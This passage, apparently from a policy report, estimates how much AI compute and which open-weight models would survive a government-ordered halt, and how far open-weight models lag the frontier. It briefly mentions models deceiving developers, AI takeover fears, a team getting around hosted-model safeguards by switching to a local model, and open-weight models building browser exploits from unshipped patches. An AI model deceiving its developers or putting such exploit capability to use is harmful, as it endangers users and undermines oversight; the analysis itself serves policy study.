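The other 29% of the chips sold, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, had very different owners. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

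| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, including smuggled chips | 1.9 million |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX | 550,000 |
| Tesla (September 2025, training only) | 120,000 |
| Everyone else | About 2.4 million |

"Everyone else" includes dozens of specialist clouds and many government-backed projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. A shutdown limited to the hyperscalers would also miss some of the world's largest sites. For example, xAI has nearly all of its 550,000 H100-equivalents in two data centers around Memphis, Tennessee.

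### How many copies those chips could run

A one-terabyte model fits on 16 H100s, so 4.6 million H100s could hold about 290,000 copies. That count overstates how much AI the chips would provide, because 16 chips leave each copy little memory for conversations. With more chips per copy, the same 4.6 million would hold fewer copies but could serve far more people. The table's totals are rough calculations that use the same assumptions as the estimate for China, including 3.5 gigabytes per conversation.

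| Model | Chips per copy | Copies | Conversations per copy | Total conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-terabyte model | 16 | 290,000 | 80 | 23 million |
| Kimi K3, bare minimum | 20 | 230,000 | 11 | 2.6 million |
| Kimi K3, as reportedly recommended | 64 | 73,000 | 1,000 | 73 million |

If 99% of the remaining chips were also shut down, the last 1% could still hold 2,900 copies of the one-terabyte model. They could instead run about 725 well-equipped copies of Kimi K3, serving about 700,000 conversations or agents at once. Enforcement that is 99% effective would still leave enough AI for a large company or a large group of hackers.

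These figures rely on Epoch AI's ownership data, which end in December 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow two- to threefold during the year, which would put 32 to 48 million H100-equivalents in operation by the end of 2026. If the hyperscalers' share hasn't changed, closing their data centers would leave roughly 9 to 14 million, enough to run 145,000 to 220,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each.

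### Closing only the frontier developers

A government might prefer to close only the companies that build the strongest models, which would idle much less hardware than closing the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading American developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
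|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million chips running. The low ends add up to 27% and the high ends to 55%, though the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, which might add another 5% of world capacity.

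Many people overestimate chatbots' share of AI computing, probably because chatbots are the AI they know. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other firms. DeepMind shares the other half with the systems that rank search results and choose advertisements. In mid-2025, Meta used roughly half of its chips to decide which posts and ads people see. Smaller AI developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and biology and robotics projects use many of the world's other AI chips.

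An order that closed only the five developers would leave about 9.9 million H100-equivalents running (range roughly 7 to 12 million), assuming the chips those developers had used stayed idle. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so unless the order also covered the hardware, Amazon or Oracle could rent the same machines to someone running DeepSeek a week later.

### Closing every data center

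If governments closed every data center in the world, including those in China, people would still have their own computers. The 20 million figure leaves these out because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only chips built specifically for AI.

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, counted roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Three years at that rate comes to about 100 million cards, not counting gaming laptops and older cards that still work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 4060, a common mid-range card, runs at 3% to 6% of that speed, depending on the type of 8-bit arithmetic. If the average card is about as fast as an RTX 4060, those 100 million cards would equal roughly 3 to 6 million H100s. That is about as much computing power as everyone except the hyperscalers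 had in data centers at the end of 2025.

This estimate is crude and much too high as a measure of what anyone could pool. An RTX 4060 has only 8 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights would fill at least 195 of them. If those cards were in 195 homes and each handover between them took a twentieth of a second, the network would need about ten seconds to produce a single token. Somebody would also have to persuade the owners to take part, and most of them bought their cards to play games. Salad has advertised about 60,000 gaming GPUs, which is only 0.06% of 100 million.

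The cards are more useful when each runs its own copy of a model. If one in ten has at least 16 gigabytes of memory, about 10 million computers could each run a compressed model with 27 billion weights.

The comparison below uses the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The remaining capacities are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, except the last, which comes from the graphics-card shipments.

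| What closes | Capacity closed | Capacity left (H100-equivalents) | Copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 38% | 9.9 million (7–12 million) | 154,000 |
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 4.6 million (3.5–5.8 million) | 73,000 |
| Every data center | 100% | 3–6 million on paper, in gaming cards | Almost none at a useful speed |

### How much use would stop

The share of computing capacity that closes is a poor guide to the share of AI use that stops, since one chip may be training a model while another serves thousands of customers. A better starting point is how much people use open-weight models, which other companies can keep running when the frontier developers stop. Published figures for open-weight use range from under 5% to almost 70%.

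Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on AI in business, reports that open models account for 19% of enterprise use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has a stake in how large the open models' share looks. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would bring in about 4% of the money, so the report's usage and spending figures are consistent. The article also says the core data came from a survey of 400 decision-makers at American companies.

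Reported shares of open-weight models are higher on gateways, services that pass customers' requests to many different models. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models went from 7.3% of tokens in July 2026 to 30.9% in November on the gateway run by Databricks, a data company. More than 10,000 organizations use that gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

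Vercel reports in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that open-weight models' share of tokens on its gateway, which is popular with web developers, rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the share reached 56% in August. Through July, Vercel counted only four Chinese developers as open-weight, so its figures for those months probably miss some use of models such as Qwen and Llama. The share was highest on OpenRouter, another gateway, where the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models generated 69% of the tokens from models that could be classified.

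| Where | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' report, September 2026 | 19% | 4% |
| Databricks, November 2026 | 31% | Not reported |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 9% (July) |
| OpenRouter, mid-2026 | 69% | Not reported |

Gateway customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to shop around, and gateways handle little of the world's traffic. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts OpenRouter at about 3 trillion tokens a day when China was using 140 trillion. OpenRouter has grown since then, but its data still doesn't include companies that buy Claude directly from Anthropic or people who use ChatGPT at home.

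Token counts also overstate the role of models that do long, repetitive jobs. An agent that rereads its whole history at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person does in a year. Menlo Ventures reports that agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. Business Standard (2026) reports that in mid-2026 open models led OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. A DeepSeek model took the lead in requests only in August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

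Open models have a much lower share when all use is counted, including consumer chatbots and Google's search features. In 2025 Tunguz estimated in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* that open models handled 1% to 3% of all inference. Menlo's figure for enterprises that year was 11%. If the ratio between these two figures still holds, open models would now have about 2% to 5% of all use. Both this range and Tunguz's estimate are guesses, but the range is probably closer to the share across society as a whole than OpenRouter's 69%.

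### Open-weight models on the hyperscalers' machines

A shutdown of the hyperscalers would also stop many open-weight models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the hyperscalers' clouds all offer open-weight models. The 31% open-weight share that Databricks publishes counts only models hosted on its own platform, which runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most of that 31% would presumably stop if those clouds did.

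The best evidence of use outside the hyperscalers comes from Together AI and Fireworks, two companies that specialize in serving open-weight models. Together AI says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion a day, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Their combined total is about 1,600 trillion a month, compared with the 2,900 trillion that Menlo's report gives for all open models. If the two counts are comparable, these companies serve a little over half of open-model use, or about 10% of all enterprise AI use.

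As a rough estimate, up to 19% of enterprise AI use would continue on the first day if the frontier developers stopped operating. If the hyperscalers' data centers closed as well, perhaps 10% would continue, or less if Together AI and Fireworks rent some of their machines from hyperscalers. The share would be even smaller among consumers outside China, who mostly use hosted chatbots.

Use would then recover as people moved to whatever was still running. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and between June and July three in four of its larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their use from one model to another. How far use recovered would depend on how many chips remained. If only the frontier developers were closed, enough capacity would remain that most customers could probably find a substitute. If the hyperscalers were shut down, customers would be competing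 for less than a third of the chips, some of which are in China, and prices would rise sharply. Hospitals, banks and well-funded criminal groups could outbid students and hobbyists.

### The strongest model still running

Closing the hyperscalers' data centers would not be enough to stop even the frontier models. OpenAI also rents chips from CoreWeave, and in spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the Memphis data centers, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies could keep their best models running on those chips for far fewer customers. To stop those models, a government would also have to send the developers an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

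The strongest model left would then be the best open-weight one. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 it was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Open and closed developers have both released stronger models since. The gap varies a lot by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on work in a computer terminal, close to the 88.8 of OpenAI's Sol. In professional knowledge work it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the developers' own tests.

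Closing more data centers would hardly lower that ceiling. Kimi K3 fits on 20 H100s, about 0.0004% of the 4.6 million that would remain without the hyperscalers. If a government closed nearly all the remaining data centers, fewer people could use the model, but those who still had access would get the same answers as before.

The best AI that people could still run would get further worse only if nobody could put enough chips together for the larger models. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. Mozilla presumably meant an older type of server, since some new ones can hold Kimi K3.

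Even if every data center closed, some people would still have more hardware than a single gaming card. In October 2026 Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that the model runs on two Mac Studios, desktop computers that Apple sells to video editors.

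## How that share changes over time

The five hyperscalers own a growing share of the world's AI chips, so closing their data centers would stop a larger fraction of AI computing than it would have two years ago. But it would also leave far more chips running, because the total number of chips has grown much faster than the hyperscalers' share. What people could do with those chips depends on the capability lag, which is how far the best open-weight models are behind the frontier. Most estimates of the lag are between three and seven months.

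### A larger share and a larger remainder

The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, so everyone else's fell from 37% to 29%. Meanwhile, the world's total capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's sales data. The two quarters ended 1.75 years apart, which gives:

- Growth of the total: 3.3^1.75 ≈ 8.1-fold
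- Growth of the hyperscalers' part: 8.1 × 71 ÷ 63 ≈ 9.1-fold
- Growth of everyone else's part: 8.1 × 29 ÷ 37 ≈ 6.3-fold

The quarterly sales figures are consistent with this. They add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2024, and 37% of that is roughly 920,000. By the end of 2025, companies other than the hyperscalers had 5.8 million, which is more than all buyers, including the hyperscalers, had bought by September 2024.

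The amount held by everyone else would shrink only if the hyperscalers' share rose much faster. With the total growing 3.3-fold a year, everyone else's share would have to fall from 29% to below 9% in a year, but it has been falling by four or five percentage points a year. Even if the total only doubled, their share would have to drop below 15%.

Larger models offset part of the growth in chips outside the hyperscalers. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K2 fit on 12 H100s in 2025, and Kimi K3's needed 20 a year later. The number of those outside chips grew about 2.9-fold a year, so the number of copies of Moonshot's newest model they could hold still grew about 1.7-fold. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, though.

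### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to find when a closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, at 368 points.

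A lag in months and a gap in points can change separately. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag grew to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model.

The gap in points between open and closed models jumps when a company releases a stronger closed model. According to Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, with 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. That was about six points below the best closed model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost eight points.

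A lag of the same number of months is also a larger gap in scores when the frontier is moving fast. Judging by Raschka's scores, the frontier rose by roughly 14 points between June and September 2026 and by about 31 between September and December. A three-month lag therefore meant a gap about twice as large in December as in September.

The choice of index matters even more. Kimi K3 is a good example because several people measured it around its release in July 2026. Most of the figures below come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and the second comes from Raschka.

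| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview, counted from its launch | About 11 months |

The Intelligence Index runs from 0 to 100, so scores bunch together near the top. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index. The ECI has no upper limit. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best explains each model's results.

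The last row gives a forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where those models are now. Nobody can measure the forward-looking lag yet, so scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models until it met the estimated score of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to selected partners in April. The plausible range was about 9 to 14 months.

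### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and eight points for the year so far. Epoch uses a lenient rule that matches the best open-weight model each day with the latest frontier model that was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

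Mozilla found a similar lag, about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is often longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

Researchers have studied cybersecurity most closely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. It did worse in a simulated attack on a company network, where it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

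AISI warned that it could not predict from its result how soon open-weight models would match the large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By October, open-weight models had come close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. But the top score among closed models had by then risen to 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

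| Date | Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity tasks and a simulated attack | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
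| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |

Many of these tests use public benchmarks, and developers can train models on similar questions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps secret, Kimi K3 still scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro, according to scaling01. In spring 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on public ones.

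Private tests can also make the lag look longer than it is. Researchers who want to keep their questions away from a model's developer often run the model through another company, and a faulty setup there can lower the model's score.

### Models that fit on a gaming card

Epoch AI made the estimate of 6 to 12 months for models on a single gaming card in August 2025, using four benchmarks. On one of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights scored 53 in July 2025, eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

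Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate in months, but Epoch AI's May 2026 data allow a rough one. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights would fit on an RTX 5090 if compressed to four bits per weight. Its hosted version scored about 145 on the ECI in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April 2025, which suggests a lag of about ten months. The Qwen score could easily be off by several points, and compressing the model would lower it a little.

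### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between frontier and open models moves in cycles. A frontier company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and catch up. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024, and an open-weight model matched it 8.5 months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current period of AI agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle.

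That trend is based on three cycles, and the last figure depends on the starting model. It is six months if counted from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

Extrapolating such trends has a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and projected that open-weight models would catch up with closed models on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found them three months behind on the related Progress Index. Dborin's own average of 18 benchmarks had shown a steady lag of just under five months.

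Mozilla found that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But scaling01 puts the recent doubling time for AI in software engineering at about four months, and if closed models improved at that pace, they would keep nearly all their lead.

The evidence doesn't show a clear trend in either direction. AISI's lag in cybersecurity became shorter, while Epoch AI's general one became slightly longer.

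### Why open-weight models stay close behind

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the frontier companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open-weight developers can still catch up through algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data that reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

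Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The low estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. The high estimate covers 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages, and measures how little compute developers needed to match existing models.

A developer with a tenth of the computing can match a frontier model once the computing required has fallen tenfold. The time this takes, in years, is log 10 ÷ log (yearly progress):

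- At threefold a year: 2.1 years
- At sixtyfold a year: 0.56 years, or about seven months

The observed lags fit the high estimate much better. Epoch AI thinks the largest companies probably still find new methods at least as fast as smaller developers do, since they can afford more experiments. Others then copy those methods. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

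Distillation also helps the followers. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the computing they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation can therefore transfer only part of a large model's ability to a small one.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 mainly to using known methods on a larger scale, including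 better data and model design.

The lag also depends on which developers choose to publish their weights. Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving away from releasing them. If Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the lag on December 3 could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days, unless another Chinese model scored in between.

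All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Frontier companies often have stronger models they haven't released. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay between Mythos and the public release of Fable at 114 days, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. The lag behind the companies' internal models could therefore be several months longer.

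### What changes after a halt begins

Suppose a halt shuts down frontier developers' services and stops their training, but leaves other people with some chips and every published model. Some causes of catching up would stop at once, and others would continue.

| Driver | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at the frontier | New closed models | Nothing, unless a developer defies the halt |
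| Distillation | New answers from closed models | Training on saved answers, or on those of strong open-weight models |
| Copying of methods | New discoveries to copy | Use of published research and of what former employees know |
| Algorithmic progress | Large experiments | Smaller experiments on the remaining chips |
| Publication | Legal releases in countries that joined | Releases elsewhere, and leaks |

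Saved answers could last a long time. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

When a halt freezes the frontier, the forward-looking lag becomes the more important lag, because it is the time the remaining developers would need to reach the level where everyone else stopped. The forecast of about 11 months for Chinese models assumed that they would still have new frontier models to learn from. During a halt they would probably need longer, but the level they had to reach would no longer rise.

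If only the hyperscalers closed, the other owners of AI chips would still have enough hardware for large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,900 H100s could perform in 90 days if each managed about 400 trillion operations per second in practice. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by a more speculative estimate, and would need about 160,000 H100s for the same time. That is less than 3% of the 5.8 million H100-equivalents that the hyperscalers did not own at the end of 2025, and xAI alone had more than three times the number needed. These figures cover only the final training run, and AI companies use most of their computing for experiments.

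If every data center closed, training at data-center scale would end, since decentralized runs are still far smaller. People could still fine-tune and merge the models they had, compress them better and write better software for agents. But small experiments would miss some discoveries. According to Epoch AI, certain advances save more computing as training runs get larger, including the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

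A long halt would have to deal with both better methods and new chips. If 1% of the world's chips stayed in use and algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, those chips could train in the fifth year what the entire stock could train at the start. At sixtyfold a year, this would take about 14 months. Progress would almost certainly be slower with so few chips for experiments. But the number of chips not held by hyperscalers has been doubling about every eight months, and that growth could continue if the halt didn't restrict chip production and sales.

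## Whether it matters if the surviving models trail the frontier

If a halt stopped every hosted model, the best open-weight models would still be running, some months behind the frontier. Some people find this lag reassuring because they expect the worst dangers to come from the strongest models. The lag does help when the danger is a hosted model that its developer can no longer trust, but it helps much less against people who misuse a model they have already downloaded.

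### The case for being reassured

The strongest models are hosted, so the most dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving a developer or helping a novice make a biological weapon, will probably appear first on servers that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic controls. A government could have such a model switched off in an evening, as happened with Fable 5. Open-weight models would reach the same level later, when people knew what to expect.

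*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this argument to the fear that AI might take over. It estimates that closed models lead by about six months. If those models are aligned, meaning they do what their developers intend, they could spend that time warning people about dangerous open-weight models and planning a defense. According to the essay, defenders would probably keep the advantage even after that. AISI similarly describes the lag in cybersecurity as "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models.

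Published models that survive a halt are also less worrying because the halt would remove most of the chips needed to run them on a large scale. Kryś and colleagues add that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and good defenses emerge.

Some test results support this view. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3's hacking skills shortly before Moonshot released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests whether a model can build a complete attack from a given software vulnerability. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 was only about one to five months behind on general tests, so an open-weight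 model can trail by more in a dangerous skill than it does on general tests.

### Absolute ability and rank

A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous, because its danger depends mainly on what it can do, not on how it compares with newer models. *The Closing Window* calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm, help substantially to develop another model that can, or be modified to do either. If an open-weight model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it can still do so after OpenAI releases a stronger model.

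Models that trail the frontier can also be good enough for ordinary work. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but still sometimes writes code with the much weaker Qwen3.6 27B, and suggests that there are "absolute breakpoints" past which people keep using open-weight models on their own merits.

A model's rank does matter when AI systems work against each other. If a bank's AI finds a flaw before an attacker's AI does, the bank can fix it in time. But a full halt would switch off the bank's better model. If every hosted model had stopped on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the frontier by Raschka's count, would, without improving, have become the strongest model still running.

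### What defenders would keep

Flaws that defenders fixed before a halt would stay fixed. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the article that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever.

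Defenders could also run open-weight models. After an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's security team asked hosted models to analyze the attack, but safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, Willison reports. A halt that also banned downloaded models would take this option away from law-abiding companies, while attackers could keep their copies.

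Even with equal models, attackers may have the advantage for now. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defenses aren't yet reliable enough.

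Security fixes can help attackers, who study a published fix to learn what was wrong and then attack people who haven't received the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, and a victim would only have needed to click once. More than 200 million people use Firefox, according to Mantell and Stewart.

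A government could let defenders keep using the strongest hosted models, much as it let selected organizations back onto Mythos 5 before others in June. That would preserve the defenders' lead, but the halt would be incomplete. Rival governments might also suspect that the exempted models were being used for more than defense.

### When a halt comes too late

The lag gives governments a deadline. Let T be the date when the frontier first reaches a dangerous level, L the lag, and H the date of the halt. At the time of the halt, the best open-weight models are at about the level the frontier had reached at H − L. Dangerous copies therefore survive if:

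H − L > T, or equivalently H > T + L

The halt is too late if governments take longer than the lag to notice the danger and act on it.

Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, the average that Epoch AI found for early 2026, and a hosted model first becomes dangerous on January 1, 2027. Testers need three months to discover this, and governments need two more to agree on a halt, which begins on June 1. By then, open-weight models have reached the frontier's February 1 level, and people have been able to download dangerous ones since about May 1.

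The result depends heavily on the lag. The table keeps the other dates the same and uses the range of recent estimates.

| Lag | Open-weight models become dangerous | Time left after the discovery on April 1 | Halt on June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 1 | None | Two months late |
| 4 months | May 1 | One month | One month late |
| 7 months | August 1 | Four months | Two months early |

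In the last row, the halt also has to stop developers from finishing and publishing stronger open-weight models. Otherwise open-weight models would still reach the dangerous level later.

Detecting the danger may take longer than three months. *The Closing Window* warns that nobody knows how to measure whether a model has crossed some of the most important thresholds, and that the signs may become clear only afterward. Özcan and colleagues fear that people will recognize a dangerous level only after someone has released and misused a model that reached it. The halt would then come too late, because open-weight models would already have crossed the threshold.

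Governments can move quickly when they need only one company's cooperation. The order against Fable 5 came three days after its release. But several countries negotiating a halt could easily take longer to agree on a text than the time by which the surviving models trail the frontier.

The lag that matters is the one for the dangerous skill, which may differ from the average. For hacking, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail by six to seven months. But if a developer kept a dangerous model to itself for several months before releasing it, the lag began when the developer first had the model, and outsiders may not know that.

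People could also get more out of the surviving models after a halt. In a small comparison from May 2026, Iozzo found that better software around open-weight models closed most of their gap with Anthropic's Opus in finding bugs (*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*). If such improvements are worth two months of progress and the lag is four months, the halt would have to come by March 1, a month before anyone in the example had noticed the danger.

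The security research group Lyptus measures AI models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Open-weight models can therefore complete hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

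But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the measured rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress, much more than the lag behind the frontier. A government that tested models with small token budgets might think it had months left when it had none.

The deadline may already apply to one ability. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risks in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, they will be able to do the same between April and July 2027. This estimate is uncertain because open-weight developers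 may take more or less time to match such a large jump than gradual progress. A government that considers this ability too dangerous to spread should still plan for the earlier date.

### Harm that needs only a few copies

Kryś and colleagues are right that some harms need a lot of chips. A government that wanted AI to read all its citizens' messages, or a company that wanted to replace millions of workers, could hardly do it with the machines left after a strict halt.

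Hacking a single company takes far less. AISI tested models on its simulated company network with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the least progress, and none of the attempts faced active defenders, so these prices don't show what a successful attack on a real company would cost. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

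If a halt raised the price of computing a hundredfold, a Firefox attack like the ones GLM-5.3 built would cost about $100,000. That would put off most petty criminals, but a state or a large criminal group could still pay it to be able to break into so many people's computers.

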